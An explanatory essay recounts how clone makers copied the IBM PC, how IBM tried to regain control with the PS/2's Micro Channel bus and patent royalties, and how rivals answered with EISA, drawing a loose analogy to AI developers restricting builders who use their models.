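# IBM's PS/2 and restricted AI models: what one platform owner's attempt to regain control predicts for AI developers

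## How did others come to copy the IBM PC, and why compare AI models with it?

The IBM Personal Computer went on sale on August 12, 1981. By 1984 it and its imitators dominated the personal computer market, and by 1985 the imitators' combined share was about equal to IBM's. IBM had designed the machine but owned very little of what was inside it. In April 1987 the company tried to regain control of the PC with the PS/2, a new line of computers with proprietary expansion slots, and demanded royalties from rivals. The rivals created their own standard, and IBM never regained control.

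AI developers now face a comparable choice. Other firms build products on their models, and each developer has to decide how much those firms may do. IBM's case is useful because it is over, though people still disagree about why it ended as it did.

A *platform* is a product that other firms build on. The *platform owner* sets its technical design and terms of use, and a *builder* is a firm whose product runs on it or plugs into it. IBM owned the PC platform in 1981. Lotus, which sold the spreadsheet 1-2-3 for the PC, was a builder, as were the small companies that made memory cards for it. A *clone* is another maker's computer that runs the same software and takes the same add-on cards as IBM's. Clone makers competed with IBM but depended on IBM's design, so they stood to lose if IBM changed it.

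### What IBM owned in the PC

IBM's team had only 30 days to produce a prototype and took less, according to Hackaday's *The IBM PC That Broke IBM* (2017). In August 1980, a business plan persuaded senior management to continue the project. The plan called for standard parts, which kept the risk low and meant that store employees could repair the machine. It also called for an open architecture, partly because many IBM employees used the Apple II, a home computer with expansion slots.

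Intel supplied the PC's processor, the 8088, and could sell the same chip to anybody. IBM chose it over Intel's 8086 because it thought the 8086 was powerful enough to compete with IBM's existing products, and the 8088 was also cheaper.

Microsoft supplied the operating system, the program that manages files and starts other programs. IBM sold it as PC DOS, but the contract let Microsoft sell its own version, MS-DOS, for other companies' machines. Within a year Microsoft had licensed MS-DOS to more than 70 companies.

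A *bus* is the electrical pathway, including its slots, that connects add-on cards to the rest of a computer. The PC's bus had a 62-pin connector that took much of its design from the Datamaster, an earlier IBM business machine. OS/2 Museum's *The IBM PC, 41 Years Ago* shows the similarity in two diagrams. IBM printed the diagram of the PC's connector in the computer's manual. For the PC/AT, a faster model released in 1984, IBM widened the bus from 8 bits to 16 and kept it compatible with old cards. Clone makers used this bus freely and later named it Industry Standard Architecture, or *ISA*.

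The remaining part was the BIOS (basic input/output system), the code that starts the computer and gives programs a standard way to reach the keyboard, screen and disks. It is stored permanently in a chip. David Bradley, an engineer from the Datamaster team, wrote it, as he discusses in a long interview, Thomsen's *IBM PC* (2021). IBM held the copyright, but it wanted others to build for the PC and they needed the details, so it printed the full listing in its Technical Reference manual. IBM addressed the manual to programmers, engineers and "interested persons who have a need to know" how the machine worked.

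So a rival in 1982 could buy the processor from Intel, license the operating system from Microsoft and learn the bus design from IBM's published documentation. The remaining obstacle was about eight kilobytes of start-up code.

### Copying the BIOS in a clean room

Copyright protects the text of a program but not what the program does, so a company could lawfully write a BIOS that behaved exactly like IBM's, provided it took none of IBM's code. Proving that it had taken none was difficult. A programmer who had read IBM's listing might reproduce pieces of it from memory, and two programs that do the same small job tend to look alike even if neither was copied.

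Clone makers solved this by splitting the work between people who had read IBM's code and people who had never seen it. Rod Canion, who founded Compaq with two other managers from Texas Instruments, describes the procedure in the Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*. Compaq's lawyers had warned that anyone who even glanced at the code could taint the project, so one engineer read it and wrote a specification of what it did. For displaying a character on the screen, for example, such a specification would record where a program places the character, which request number it sends and what then appears, but not the instructions IBM's code used to do it. The engineer passed the specification "through a doorway or a window," as Canion puts it, to a programmer who had never seen IBM's code and who wrote a new BIOS from scratch. The whole effort took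 nine months.

Phoenix Software Associates, a small firm that wrote a BIOS to sell to others, went further. A former employee recalled on the ClassicCmp (2004) mailing list that Phoenix looked for programmers who had never opened IBM's manual or written for that family of Intel chips. It found some who knew a Texas Instruments processor, and they reportedly produced "appropriately odd-looking code," which another group tested. The employee had turned the job down, so the account is secondhand, but it also notes that customers would have been reluctant to buy the code without an assurance that would stand up in court.

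Columbia Data Products introduced the first clone with a clean-room BIOS in June 1982, and Compaq announced its Portable that November. Both took this precaution before they could be sure the law required it. No American appeals court had held that copyright covers code stored in a chip until *Apple v. Franklin* in August 1983. Phoenix began licensing its BIOS in 1984, and manufacturers no longer had to develop their own. In *IBM Competitors Scramble to Produce Clones of Firm's Personal Computer AT*, a Wall Street Journal report, Kneale (1985) counted 15 computer makers that had agreed to buy Phoenix's imitation of the PC/AT code. Phoenix offered liability insurance with it, in case IBM sued.

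IBM sued companies that had not used a clean room. It sued Eagle Computer in February 1984, and the two settled at once without payment, according to The Silicon Underground's *Eagle Computer*, but Eagle could not sell its machines until it had a new BIOS. Corona Data Systems settled a similar suit. IBM was still enforcing its copyright in 1987, when Matsushita paid to settle a claim over a shipment of Panasonic computers and blamed a design error. Tech Monitor's *Matsushita Acknowledges Infringement and Settles with IBM* reports that a US customs officer had found the infringement by running a test program on one of the machines.

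Columbia and Compaq never faced such a suit. Copyright law gave IBM no claim against a properly written BIOS, so IBM had less choice than the Computer History Museum's *Send in the Clones* suggests in saying that it "tolerated" compatible machines. Independent creation is no defense against a patent claim, however, and IBM would rely on patents when it designed *Micro Channel*, the PS/2's proprietary bus.

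### Why buyers stayed with the design and not with IBM

A computer needed more than a lawful BIOS to sell. Texas Instruments, Tandy and several other large manufacturers at first sold machines that ran MS-DOS but differed from the PC inside, expecting better hardware to win buyers. But programs such as Lotus 1-2-3 got their speed by writing directly to the PC's screen memory, bypassing both the operating system and the BIOS, so they failed on hardware that differed even slightly. Tandy promoted its Tandy 2000 of 1983 as faster and more expandable than the IBM PC, then had to admit that many PC programs would not run on it. Tandy later sold the Tandy 1000, which was compatible with the IBM PC but not with the Tandy 2000.

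The Tandy 2000 failed because of the PC's *installed base*, the equipment, software and skills that users already have and want to keep using. Anyone who left it faced a *switching cost*, which is what a user or builder must spend or lose to move to another platform. An office had to replace its programs and retrain its staff. A software company had to rewrite its product for a machine that few people owned. Peter Norton had once urged programmers to write for many kinds of computer. He tried to do this with his Norton Utilities, but by early 1985 he had concluded that there was no practical way to do it for most of those computers.

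IBM knew this well from its mainframes. Once a customer had joined the users of the System/360, a family of large computers from the 1960s, "we knew we could keep him there a very long time," said IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., as quoted by the history blog The Digital Antiquarian. PC customers were just as reluctant to leave the PC design, but IBM was no longer the only company selling it. An office could replace an IBM PC with a Compaq and keep its programs and cards, so the installed base did almost nothing to keep customers with IBM.

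Compaq built its business on that gap. "We didn't want to copy their computer!" Canion told the Internet History Podcast. The company wanted to run the software that other people had written for the IBM PC. Its engineers kept working until all of it ran, and were surprised that competitors had stopped before that point. According to the podcast, Compaq sold 53,000 Portables for $111 million in the first year, while the Computer History Museum puts first-year sales above $150 million. Canion says Compaq also licensed its own, more compatible version of DOS back to Microsoft, which sold it to the other clone makers.

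Cloning was still a difficult business. Kneale reported in April 1985 that IBM was cutting its prices by 15% or more a year and that three publicly held clone makers, including Columbia and Eagle, had reported combined losses of $73.5 million. Individual firms failed, but the group grew. Kneale put the IBM PC family at about 30% of the personal computer market and the clones at another 30%. By 1986, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *IBM's New Flavor*, the clone makers' combined revenue far exceeded IBM's personal computer sales, and business customers had begun to say "the MS-DOS standard" instead of "IBM clone."

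### The Deskpro 386

Until then the clone makers had followed IBM. When Intel brought out the 80286 processor, Compaq and others believed they had to wait for IBM to use it first, and they copied the PC/AT once it appeared. The next chip, the 80386, handled data 32 bits at a time instead of 16, and IBM hesitated to use it. Bill Gates of Microsoft later recalled that people at IBM did not trust the chip or think Intel would finish it. The columnist John Dvorak guessed in 1986 that IBM feared for the profits of its midrange computers, which would be the same worry as with the 8086.

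Compaq went ahead alone and unveiled the Deskpro 386 on September 9, 1986, at the Palladium nightclub in New York. PCjs Machines' *A COMPAQ DeskPro 386 Mystery Solved* (2019) recounts that Gates and Intel's chairman, Gordon Moore, spoke, followed by leaders from Lotus and the database company Ashton-Tate. The suppliers of IBM's processor and operating system, along with two well-known software companies, were helping a competitor launch the next version of IBM's platform.

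For the Deskpro 386, Compaq put a 32-bit processor into what was otherwise a 16-bit PC/AT and added one special slot for faster memory, according to OS/2 Museum's *Deskpro 386 at 30* (2016). Compaq kept the ISA bus, which slowed the new chip whenever it exchanged data with an add-on card but let customers go on using the cards they had. Prices started at $6,499, and Compaq had sold 25,000 by February 1987. Other manufacturers had 386 machines out before the end of 1986, most of them more or less copies of Compaq's. Mike Perez, who wrote the machine's technical manual, told PCjs Machines that Compaq's engineers had asked the hardware designer to leave a couple of parts out of the printed schematic in case somebody copied it.

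IBM shipped its first 386 computer, the PS/2 Model 80, in July 1987. By then, another company had been selling the most advanced PC for most of a year, so IBM may have lost control of the platform before the PS/2 existed.

### The AI counterpart

An AI model's *weights* are the numbers set by its training, and whoever holds them can run and modify the model. An *API* lets outside software use a model that stays on its developer's computers. A *wrapper* is a product that adds an interface, data or workflow to another company's model. *Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task. *Distillation* is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run, subject to its license. Under *gated access*, a developer supplies a model only to approved users, or only for use in approved places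 or for approved purposes.

A model that a developer offers through an API is thus a platform, and the companies that sell wrappers or fine-tuned versions of it are builders. Distillation is the closest equivalent to clean-room copying, since the copyist reproduces the model's behavior without taking the model itself. The comparison is loose because Compaq's engineer could read IBM's entire listing and had a short list of functions to reproduce, whereas someone who distills a model through an API has only its answers to the questions they thought to ask.

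The owners differ even more in how much they control. Only a small part of the PC belonged to IBM alone, and IBM had printed it in a manual. An AI developer that keeps its weights private keeps nearly everything to itself. IBM also could not alter a PC it had already sold, while an AI developer can change or withdraw a model that builders are using. These differences give the developer far more power over its builders than IBM had, and give builders more reason to worry about depending on it.

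How much AI developers can learn from IBM's experience depends on why IBM lost control of the PC. If IBM had already lost it by 1987, the failure of the PS/2 is weak evidence that restrictions drive builders away. Did IBM lose the PC because it tightened its restrictions, and would AI developers lose their builders if they did the same?

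## What did IBM change with the PS/2?

Soon after launching the PS/2 (Personal System/2), IBM stopped making the PC, the XT (a PC with a hard disk) and all but one model of the PC/AT (Newcom, *The Micro Channel versus the AT Bus*, BYTE magazine, 1988). The PS/2 line had a new bus and was harder to copy. IBM also charged other companies more to use its patents and wanted payment for clones they had already sold.

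Only some PS/2s had the new bus, Micro Channel. These included the Models 50 and 60, which used Intel's 80286 processor, and the Model 80, which used the 80386. The cheaper Models 25 and 30 kept the old bus, and Tech Monitor called them "PS/2s in name only." The research firm Dataquest estimated that about half of the PS/2s IBM sold in 1987 had Micro Channel. *IBM's Micro Channel Architecture* (Borrett, 1989) reports that IBM later added a faster Model 30 with the AT's bus. So only customers who wanted one of IBM's faster machines had to choose between Micro Channel and another company's computer.

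### What Micro Channel could do that ISA could not

IBM began work on the bus in 1983 because of radio interference, its chief designer, Chet Heath, told the trade weekly InfoWorld (Miller and LaPlante, *IBM Designer Sheds Light on Micro Channel Architecture*, 1987). American regulators limited the radio noise a computer could give off, and the XT had difficulty meeting the limit. IBM plated the chassis with copper and, when that was not enough, with nickel. The plating was expensive and did nothing for the customer.

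Most of the noise came from the connector between a card and the main board, according to Ardent Tool's *MCA Benefits*, a summary of an article by Heath. Current flows to the card through one pin and returns through another, and the loop between them acts as an antenna. It emits a signal proportional to the area of the loop and to the square of the frequency. ISA had only three ground pins to carry the return current, so its loops were large. Micro Channel had a ground on every fourth pin, which cut the area to one twenty-eighth. For the same amount of noise, the frequency could rise by a factor of the square root of 28, or about five. Ardent Tool gives measured limits of about 16 MHz for ISA and more than 80 MHz for Micro Channel. Elsewhere it puts ISA's limit at 30 to 34 MHz, which would make the gain closer to two and a half times.

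Micro Channel was also wider than ISA, which had 16 data lines and 24 address lines. With 24 address lines, ISA could address 2²⁴ locations, or 16 megabytes of memory. Micro Channel had 32 data lines and 32 address lines, enough to address 4 gigabytes. But only the Model 80 had the 32-bit version at first, according to *Sidebar*, an undated history of the PS/2 line. The Models 50 and 60 had 16-bit slots, so their buyers gave up their old cards without getting a wider data path.

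Speed improved most in *direct memory access*, which lets a card such as a disk controller exchange data with memory without going through the processor. Micro Channel had a burst mode that moved two bytes every 200 nanoseconds, or 10 megabytes per second. Newcom put ISA's maximum at less than 1 megabyte per second. ISA had a similar mode, but card designers rarely used it because the documentation was poor.

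Several cards with their own processors could also take turns controlling the bus. Micro Channel had 16 priority levels that decided which card went first, and a "fairness" rule that made a card wait after a burst until the others had had a turn. Heath expected this to matter once people ran several programs at once under OS/2, the operating system that IBM and Microsoft were developing.

A more immediate improvement was in *interrupts*, the signals that cards send when they need the processor's attention. An ISA card sent a brief pulse. If two cards shared a line, the processor could not tell which had sent it, so each card needed its own line, and there were few lines. A Micro Channel card kept its signal on until the processor had dealt with it, so several cards could share a line. Heath said that an AT could have at most two communications ports, while a PS/2 could have eight.

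Micro Channel also eliminated the switches that users had to set on each ISA card, which IBM's customers disliked. Heath said that setting up a system took close to an hour, and that the switches were the leading cause of service calls in which the technician found nothing wrong. Each type of Micro Channel card had an identification number and came with a disk holding a text file that listed the memory addresses, interrupts and other resources the card could use. A setup program read these files, chose settings that did not conflict and stored them in battery-powered memory. The computer sent each card its settings at startup.

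In practice this could be more trouble than the switches. Newcom found that installing a card took about as long on either bus, but removing one from a PS/2 produced the error code "165", and the user could not continue without finding the reference disk and running the setup program again. That made it awkward to lend a card to a colleague or remove one to see whether it was causing a fault.

Micro Channel was also better documented than the AT's bus. IBM published its timing, electrical and mechanical details. IBM had never published timing specifications for the AT's bus, so other companies worked them out from its circuit diagrams. In 1986 several manufacturers formed a committee to define a 32-bit successor to that bus, but the major ones stayed away to keep their 386 designs secret, and the committee disbanded without a standard.

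Few of these advantages made a PS/2 noticeably faster in 1988. The makers of the best ISA computers had moved memory to a separate 32-bit connection, as Compaq had with the Deskpro 386, and left only the slower cards on the bus. Newcom thought the fastest machines of each kind were about equal and Micro Channel was the better design, though "not overwhelmingly better." But each ISA maker's memory slot was different, so customers usually had to buy memory cards from the company that made their computer.

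### Why old programs ran but old cards did not fit

Heath told InfoWorld that the design team's priorities were, in order, safety, data integrity, system integrity, reliability, software compatibility, functionality, performance and cost. The PS/2 used the same family of Intel processors as the PC, and its new graphics system, VGA, could still behave like IBM's earlier ones, so programs that wrote directly to the screen kept working. Heath said the team could have been more inventive without the compatibility requirement.

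ISA cards did not work with Micro Channel, whose pins were half as far apart and carried different signals. Micro Channel cards were also 45% smaller. An office that moved to a Model 50 could keep its programs and its staff's skills but had to replace every modem, network card and memory card. According to Newcom, the replacements cost 10% to 50% more than the ISA equivalents because they needed more circuitry in less space. The PS/2 also took only 3.5-inch floppy disks, when most PCs used 5.25-inch disks. IBM chose the smaller disks because they were more reliable, and reliability came before compatibility on Heath's list.

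IBM had technical reasons to design a new slot, but it is harder to find a technical reason for leaving out the old slots entirely. Heath acknowledged that IBM could have "shoe-horned a 386 chip into a 286 box" with generally acceptable results, and Compaq did roughly that. A wider bus did not require dropping support for old cards either, since nine clone makers soon designed EISA, a 32-bit bus that still accepted ISA cards. *Sidebar* suggests that IBM should have put one or two ISA slots in each PS/2. IBM had already combined ISA with its new bus in the 7552, a factory computer it introduced in October 1986. An ISA slot would have brought back some of the radio noise, but IBM accepted that in the Models 25 and 30, though those models were slower.

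### Which changes made the PS/2 harder to copy?

IBM has given two accounts of its motives. In 1987 Heath denied that the company had changed the bus to make the PC proprietary. IBM's *The PS/2*, a page of company history, says the goal was partly "to potentially thwart the creation of clones." Both may be true, because the engineers started work in 1983, when there were few clones, and executives decided four years later how to license the result. One way to separate the motives is to ask which changes IBM would have wanted if nobody had been copying its computers.

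IBM would still have wanted shared interrupts, better grounding and automatic setup. The setup system did give IBM a new administrative role, since card makers had to register identification numbers with it. IBM set aside 32,000 numbers for itself and 32,000 for outside developers. It admitted that developers had struggled to get through to register, and said it had solved the problem. There is little sign that IBM meant to keep card makers out. Ardent Tool's *System Setup* describes a well-documented method for adding other companies' cards, and the *PS2 Micro Channel OEM Hardware Product Guide* (1988) lists modems and memory cards from several such companies.

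IBM also moved the circuits for graphics, printing and communications from cards to the main board. IBM says this answered a common complaint about the original PC, which had only five slots. It might well have done this even if no one had cloned its PCs. The change hurt some card makers more than clone makers, because a customer whose computer already had a printer port did not need to buy a card to add one. Tech Monitor reported that the built-in ports raised doubts about whether many cards were still needed, and that designing a card for the PS/2 was harder than for earlier PCs.

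The machine's complexity hindered clone makers somewhat, but only temporarily. *Chips fall into place* (Mini-Micro Systems, 1988) reported that they were expected to need a year or two to copy it without infringing a patent, and to find it hard to undercut IBM's price. The article also quoted a representative of Chips and Technologies, which sold chips to clone makers, as saying that IBM's design used twice as many chips as the company's own.

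Patents were a more lasting obstacle, because a clean room gave no protection against them. *Patents*, Slavotínek and Ohland's list of patents related to the PS/2, contains well over a hundred of IBM's. Their subjects include how cards take turns on the bus, the springs that ground a circuit board and the shape of the Model 50's case.

Many of these patents did not exist when clone makers had to decide what to build. IBM first applied for a patent on automatic setup on March 13, 1987, a few weeks before the launch. It received the American patent, Heath, Langgood and Valli's *Computer system with automatic initialization of pluggable option cards* (1991), more than four years later, and the European version, the European Patent Office's *Data processing system with pluggable option card* (1993), after more than six. The US patent office then kept applications secret until it granted a patent,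 so in early 1988 a clone maker could not look up which patents IBM might hold by the time the clone went on sale.

IBM added to the uncertainty by saying little about what it would license. A year after the launch, Tech Monitor reported that IBM would not disclose which parts of Micro Channel its patents covered or which parts it would license. James Minotto, who ran the British arm of the clone maker Tandon, mocked IBM's announcements as confusing. *Sugar's US bid holds key to PS/2 mystery* (Tebbutt, 1988) reports that IBM's representatives wrote to the press that "there is no such thing as a licence for the Micro Channel." IBM offered a license to its patents, but the letters warned that this did not guarantee that a company could build any particular product, because IBM also held copyrights and other rights.

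Tech Monitor reported that IBM excluded technology and trade secrets from its patent licenses, along with any right to copy its products, their outward appearance, its code or its chip layouts. Many of these exclusions are normal in patent licensing, and a clone maker could still buy a BIOS from a firm such as Phoenix. Years later, IBM did offer licenses for its AT and Micro Channel BIOSes and, according to Tech Monitor, had Phoenix handle the licensing.

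The prospect of further changes was also discouraging. Micro Channel's specification reserved some lines for future use. Heath explained this as room for growth and said IBM would never again leave itself too little. Zachmann (1990), a columnist for PC Magazine, thought it meant anyone who cloned the bus would always be catching up with IBM's next version. One IBM engineer more or less agreed, saying that by the time rivals had built something resembling Micro Channel, "we'll have made improvements in it," as Lewis reported in *Introducing the First PS2 Clones* (1988).

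Zachmann also says IBM made clear from April 1987 that by "open architecture" it meant other companies could write software and make cards for the PS/2, but could not build compatible computers. He thought IBM offered to license its patents only after months of losing market share. But Datamation's *Clone makers treading softly on PS-2 Micro Channel turf* (1987) reports that IBM had conceded by December 1987 that legal PS/2 clones were inevitable. Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 20th* records that in January 1988 several small companies announced chips and software for making such clones, and IBM threatened legal action. A company considering a clone in early 1988 therefore could not reliably tell whether IBM would permit it or sue.

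### What IBM charged

IBM owned about 9,000 American patents and 23,000 worldwide. For ten years it had charged royalties of at most 1% of a product's sales, however many of its patents the product used. In 1988 it kept that limit for products that used one patent and raised it to 5% for products that used several. Existing agreements did not change. A computer that worked like a PS/2 would almost certainly use several patents, so the higher limit would apply to clone makers.

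IBM then confirmed that it also wanted *back royalties*, payments for clones that companies had already sold. Reports differ on the rate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Will Pursue Back Fees for 'Clones' of PCs*, IBM said it would charge 1% to 5% of sales, depending on how quickly a company settled. Tech Monitor reported up to 1% on machines sold before April 1, 1988, and up to 5% on those sold later.

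Tech Monitor's version is probably more exact. Its two rates match the old and new limits in IBM's general patent policy, and Mitac, a Taiwanese clone maker, later settled for 1% of its past sales. The two reports may describe the same terms, because a company that delayed would have sold more machines at the higher rate that applied after April 1, and so would owe a larger share of its total sales.

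Any company that wanted to license PS/2 patents had to settle its back royalties first. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that IBM would sign no new agreements with "companies that refuse to recognize their liability." He said IBM would also pursue companies with no interest in the PS/2. Dataquest estimated that clone makers had sold 14.4 million computers worth $33 billion by the end of 1987. If all of them had owed 1% of those sales, the total would have been $330 million, but some had agreements with IBM that reduced or removed what they owed.

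IBM's claim had some legal basis. In *IBM's PC and AT patents (long)* (1988), an article from the newsletter Microprocessor Report, Slater identified nine IBM patents on the PC and AT designs and suspected that every compatible computer infringed several of them. IBM had applied for three of the nine on August 12, 1981, the day it announced the PC. One covered the PC's keyboard connection, and another seemed to cover any display circuit that could show both text and graphics from the same memory. IBM also held a broad patent from 1974 that covered almost any computer with a direct memory access controller.

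Some clone makers argued that IBM had lost the right to collect by waiting so long, and several were looking for earlier inventions that would invalidate the patents. Slater was surprised that IBM had not pressed its claims sooner. He suggested that most large manufacturers already had agreements with IBM, that the small ones were not worth the trouble, and that IBM was wary of antitrust claims. Companies that had built their businesses on the PC's design had gone seven years without a bill, but IBM's demand meant they could not treat that as permission to use its patents.

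### Did makers of add-on cards have to pay?

Accounts also conflict on whether card makers paid IBM. *Sidebar*, which draws mostly on 1987 issues of PC Tech Journal, says IBM charged companies that made Micro Channel computers but not those that made cards. IQ Newsletter's *MCA* (2001), written by an admirer of the bus, says card makers paid IBM up to 3% of their sales. It names no source for this, and it appeared more than a decade after the events. *Sidebar*'s account also fits better with IBM's behavior in 1987, when it was inviting companies to make cards and trying to stop them from making computers. Most card makers probably paid IBM nothing for using Micro Channel. But IBM's general policy applied to any product that used one of its patents, so it could have charged for a card that did, and a few companies may have paid for that reason.

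Some card makers faced patent fees from a company other than IBM. In 1973, Computer Automation, a small company in Irvine, California, developed a way for a computer to detect added memory automatically, and it held a patent on the method. IBM's engineers came up with something similar for the PS/2 and found the patent, and IBM licensed it in April 1987. IBM paid the company $100,000 that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patent Licensing Could Generate Millions for Computer Automation*. Computer Automation's chairman, George Pratt, believed nobody could make a PS/2 clone or a Micro Channel memory card without infringing the patent.

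Tech Monitor reported that a small manufacturer would pay $25,000 in advance, then $12 to $26 for each computer or $2 to $5 for each megabyte on a memory card. The royalty on an 8-megabyte card would be $16 to $40. Large manufacturers would pay $300,000 in advance and about half as much per unit. Computer Automation warned that neither a license from IBM nor following IBM's published specifications gave a manufacturer rights under Computer Automation's patent. A manufacturer could therefore do everything IBM asked and still owe Computer Automation money.

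### What companies agreed to pay

Lewis reported in April 1988 that Dell and Tandy, which had just announced PS/2 clones, were willing to pay between 1% and 5% of sales and that their lawyers were still negotiating. Dell was the first to announce a license. According to Tech Monitor, it agreed to pay royalties on some current and future computers and back royalties on computers it had already sold. In return, it could use IBM's current patents and some that IBM had not yet received, which reduced the uncertainty about what IBM might own later.

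Tech Monitor reported a three-year agreement under which Mitac would pay IBM a one-time fee of 1% of its relevant past sales, then royalties on its current products of 3% of US sales and 2% of sales elsewhere. The two companies would negotiate royalties on future PS/2 patents later.

These percentages apply to sales rather than profit, so even a small one can take much of a clone maker's profit. On Mitac's terms, a hypothetical clone maker with $50 million in past sales, $20 million a year in American sales and a 5% profit margin would owe $500,000 immediately and $600,000 a year. Its profit before royalties is $1 million a year, so it would lose $100,000 in the first year and keep $400,000 a year after that. It could recover the annual royalty by raising prices about 3% if it lost no customers, but clone makers competed mainly on low prices. At IBM's maximum rate of 5%, the annual royalty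 would take the entire $1 million.

A company with the same sales and a 20% margin would earn $4 million and give up 15% of it on Mitac's terms. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that small makers of cheap clones, many of them in Korea and Taiwan, would bear the heaviest burden.

They expected Compaq and Tandy to suffer much less, because both had *cross-licenses* with IBM, which let each company use certain patents held by the other. Tandy said its agreement covered every patent IBM then held that applied to its PS/2 clone, but the agreement would not cover Micro Channel patents that IBM received later (Patton and Stone, *Tandy to Ship MCA-Based PC in July*, 1988).

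Compaq's position was less secure than the analysts suggested. Its chief executive, Rod Canion, said in 1988 that the company had discussed licenses with IBM and was setting money aside, and he called the amounts IBM had mentioned "out of line." Compaq later signed a cross-license covering patents that either company had filed before July 1993. It agreed to pay IBM a fixed sum in five yearly installments, according to Tech Monitor. Unlike Mitac's royalty, that sum would not grow with sales. IBM's charges were therefore hardest on small companies that competed on price, rather than on Compaq, which had sold a 386 computer before IBM did.

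## How did clone makers and buyers respond?

In April 1988, a year after the PS/2 launch, Dell, Tandy and Olivetti announced that they would build computers with Micro Channel. Five months later Tandy and Olivetti joined seven other companies in announcing a rival bus, and Dell endorsed it. Most buyers kept choosing computers with the old ISA slots, and neither new bus replaced ISA.

### The first Micro Channel clones

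The companies did not expect to sell many Micro Channel machines at first. Lewis noted that weeks earlier, representatives of Dell and Tandy had said that no customers were demanding Micro Channel and that the AT's bus would suit most people for years. Michael Dell still did not expect "a tremendous demand", but he said many corporate customers were studying the technology. A clone would give Dell something to sell them if Micro Channel became the standard.

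The PS/2 clones were expensive. Dell expected to charge about 30% more for them than for its comparable ISA computers, Patton and Stone reported, and Tandy's 5000 MC, a 386 machine, cost $4,999 without a hard disk. LaPlante and Stone interviewed managers who bought computers for large companies for *Users' Reaction to PS/2 Clones Is Lukewarm* (1988). Richard Werbin of Chase Manhattan Bank said a dealer already gave the bank 35% off PS/2s, so IBM's own machines would probably cost it less than the clones. He wanted a clone to be at least 20% or 30% cheaper than IBM's machine. Most of the managers said they would seriously consider a PS/2 clone only if it came from Compaq, which built prototypes but never sold any.

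Zachmann thought the clones had a more basic problem, which was that few people wanted IBM's bus in another company's computer. Customers chose IBM, and Micro Channel came with the machine. Those willing to buy from another company could get a faster ISA machine for less money.

Tandy was the first to deliver, and in November 1988 its 5000 MC was still the only Micro Channel computer on sale from a company other than IBM, according to *EISA Takes on IBM's Micro Channel* (Flynn, 1988). A review in the same issue of PC Magazine found it as fast as IBM's equivalent, the Model 70, with good but imperfect compatibility. Tandy's marketing director, Ed Juge, said early results had exceeded the company's expectations. Dell had planned to start selling its two models in August, but they seem never to have reached the market. Olivetti had promised large shipments in 1988 but did not release its first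 models until July 1989.

Chip set sales give a rough idea of how few Micro Channel clones other companies were preparing to build. A chip set connects a processor to the memory and slots, and many clone makers bought theirs from specialist suppliers. Dataquest's *PC Logic Chip Sets* (1989) estimated that suppliers sold 60,000 sets for Micro Channel in 1988, less than 1% of the total, compared with 4 million for the XT's bus and another 4 million for the AT's. The count probably leaves out Tandy, since PC Magazine's reviewer found no such chip set in the 5000 MC. Other companies, including Apricot and NCR, later sold Micro Channel computers, but Zachmann described the clones' sales in early 1990 as "thoroughly underwhelming."

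### Nine companies agree on EISA

In September 1988 the small computer maker Kaypro suspended its plans for PS/2 clones. Its president wanted to wait for an announcement he expected from Compaq the following week, according to Kaypro Journal's *Follow IBM or Compaq*.

On September 13, Compaq and eight other companies announced EISA (Extended Industry Standard Architecture), a 32-bit bus that would accept ISA cards. The others were AST Research, Epson, Hewlett-Packard, NEC, Olivetti, Tandy, Wyse and Zenith, and the press called them the "Gang of Nine." PR Newswire's *Personal Computer Industry Joins Together to Announce Extended Industry Standard Architecture* (1988) lists more than 50 other supporters and says the first machines would arrive in late 1989.

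The nine had together sold more PCs than IBM in 1987, according to Flynn. IBM's main suppliers also supported them. Intel was working on the specification for EISA's chips, and Microsoft said OS/2 would run on EISA machines. IBM's engineers had expected OS/2 to make Micro Channel's advantages worth paying for, but buyers could now run it on a rival bus.

Accounts differed on what had provoked the group. Dataquest called EISA "a natural outgrowth of the outrageous licensing fees" for Micro Channel, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Alliance of 60 Firms Announces Plans to Develop New System* (1988). The members told Flynn that their main complaint was Micro Channel's incompatibility with the AT, not the 5% royalty. They had a reason to say so in public, because customers cared whether their cards would still work and had little interest in what a clone maker owed IBM. But Tandy joined even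 though it said its cross-license already covered every patent IBM then held that applied to its PS/2 clone, so the royalty was probably not Tandy's main reason.

Clone makers had failed to agree on a 32-bit bus in 1986, when the largest of them stayed away to protect their own designs. This time Compaq had developed a bus itself, EISA, and it won over the others by letting them use the technology for free. According to a later account, IBM made a last-minute offer to cooperate with Compaq on Micro Channel if it abandoned EISA, but Compaq refused.

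The nine companies had to agree unanimously on the specification, Tech Monitor reported, so Compaq could not change it alone. A law firm would handle licensing and charge other companies a $2,500 administrative fee, which, unlike IBM's usual royalty, did not grow with a company's sales. EISA was not entirely open, because developers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the specification, according to a question-and-answer sheet in the EISA Forum's copy of the announcement (1988). EISA also did not settle what companies owed on IBM's older patents, some of which EISA computers probably used too.

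Most members told Flynn that they would also sell Micro Channel products if customers wanted them, and only Compaq ruled it out. Tandy planned to sell both. Juge expected Micro Channel to appeal to the computer departments of very large companies, and EISA to buyers who did not want to depend on a single supplier.

Card makers had more to gain from a common standard, because before EISA Compaq, Tandy and Dell had each used a different 32-bit slot. IBM's Micro Channel had offered card makers a single 32-bit slot since 1987. By September 1988 customers could choose from almost 400 Micro Channel cards, but sales were uneven. Tecmar told Flynn that it had shipped 25,000 Micro Channel cards in a year and that they made up 20% of its business, though its biggest customer was IBM. They made up less than 15% of Everex's business, and its president called Micro Channel a "nonevent" for the company's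 growth. Hauppauge put its Micro Channel project aside while it studied EISA.

### How one slot took old and new cards

An EISA slot had two levels of contacts. The upper level matched the ISA slot, and the lower level carried the additional signals. Plastic keys in the slot stopped an ISA card at the upper level, where it worked as it would in a PC/AT. An EISA card had notches that fit around the keys, so it could slide further down and touch both levels.

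EISA also offered much of what Micro Channel had added to ISA. Cards could share interrupts and take turns controlling the bus. A setup program configured the new cards and helped users set the switches on their old ones.

Compatibility with ISA cards limited EISA's speed. The bus ran at 8.33 MHz, about the speed ISA cards were designed for, and moved four bytes at a time, for a maximum of about 33 megabytes per second. In PC Magazine's comparison, Davis and Stroud put existing PS/2s at no more than 20 megabytes per second but thought Micro Channel cards could reach at least 66. They criticized EISA's connector for its radio noise, the problem that had led IBM to design a new bus. They concluded that EISA machines should perform about as well as existing PS/2s, but that Micro Channel had more room to improve.

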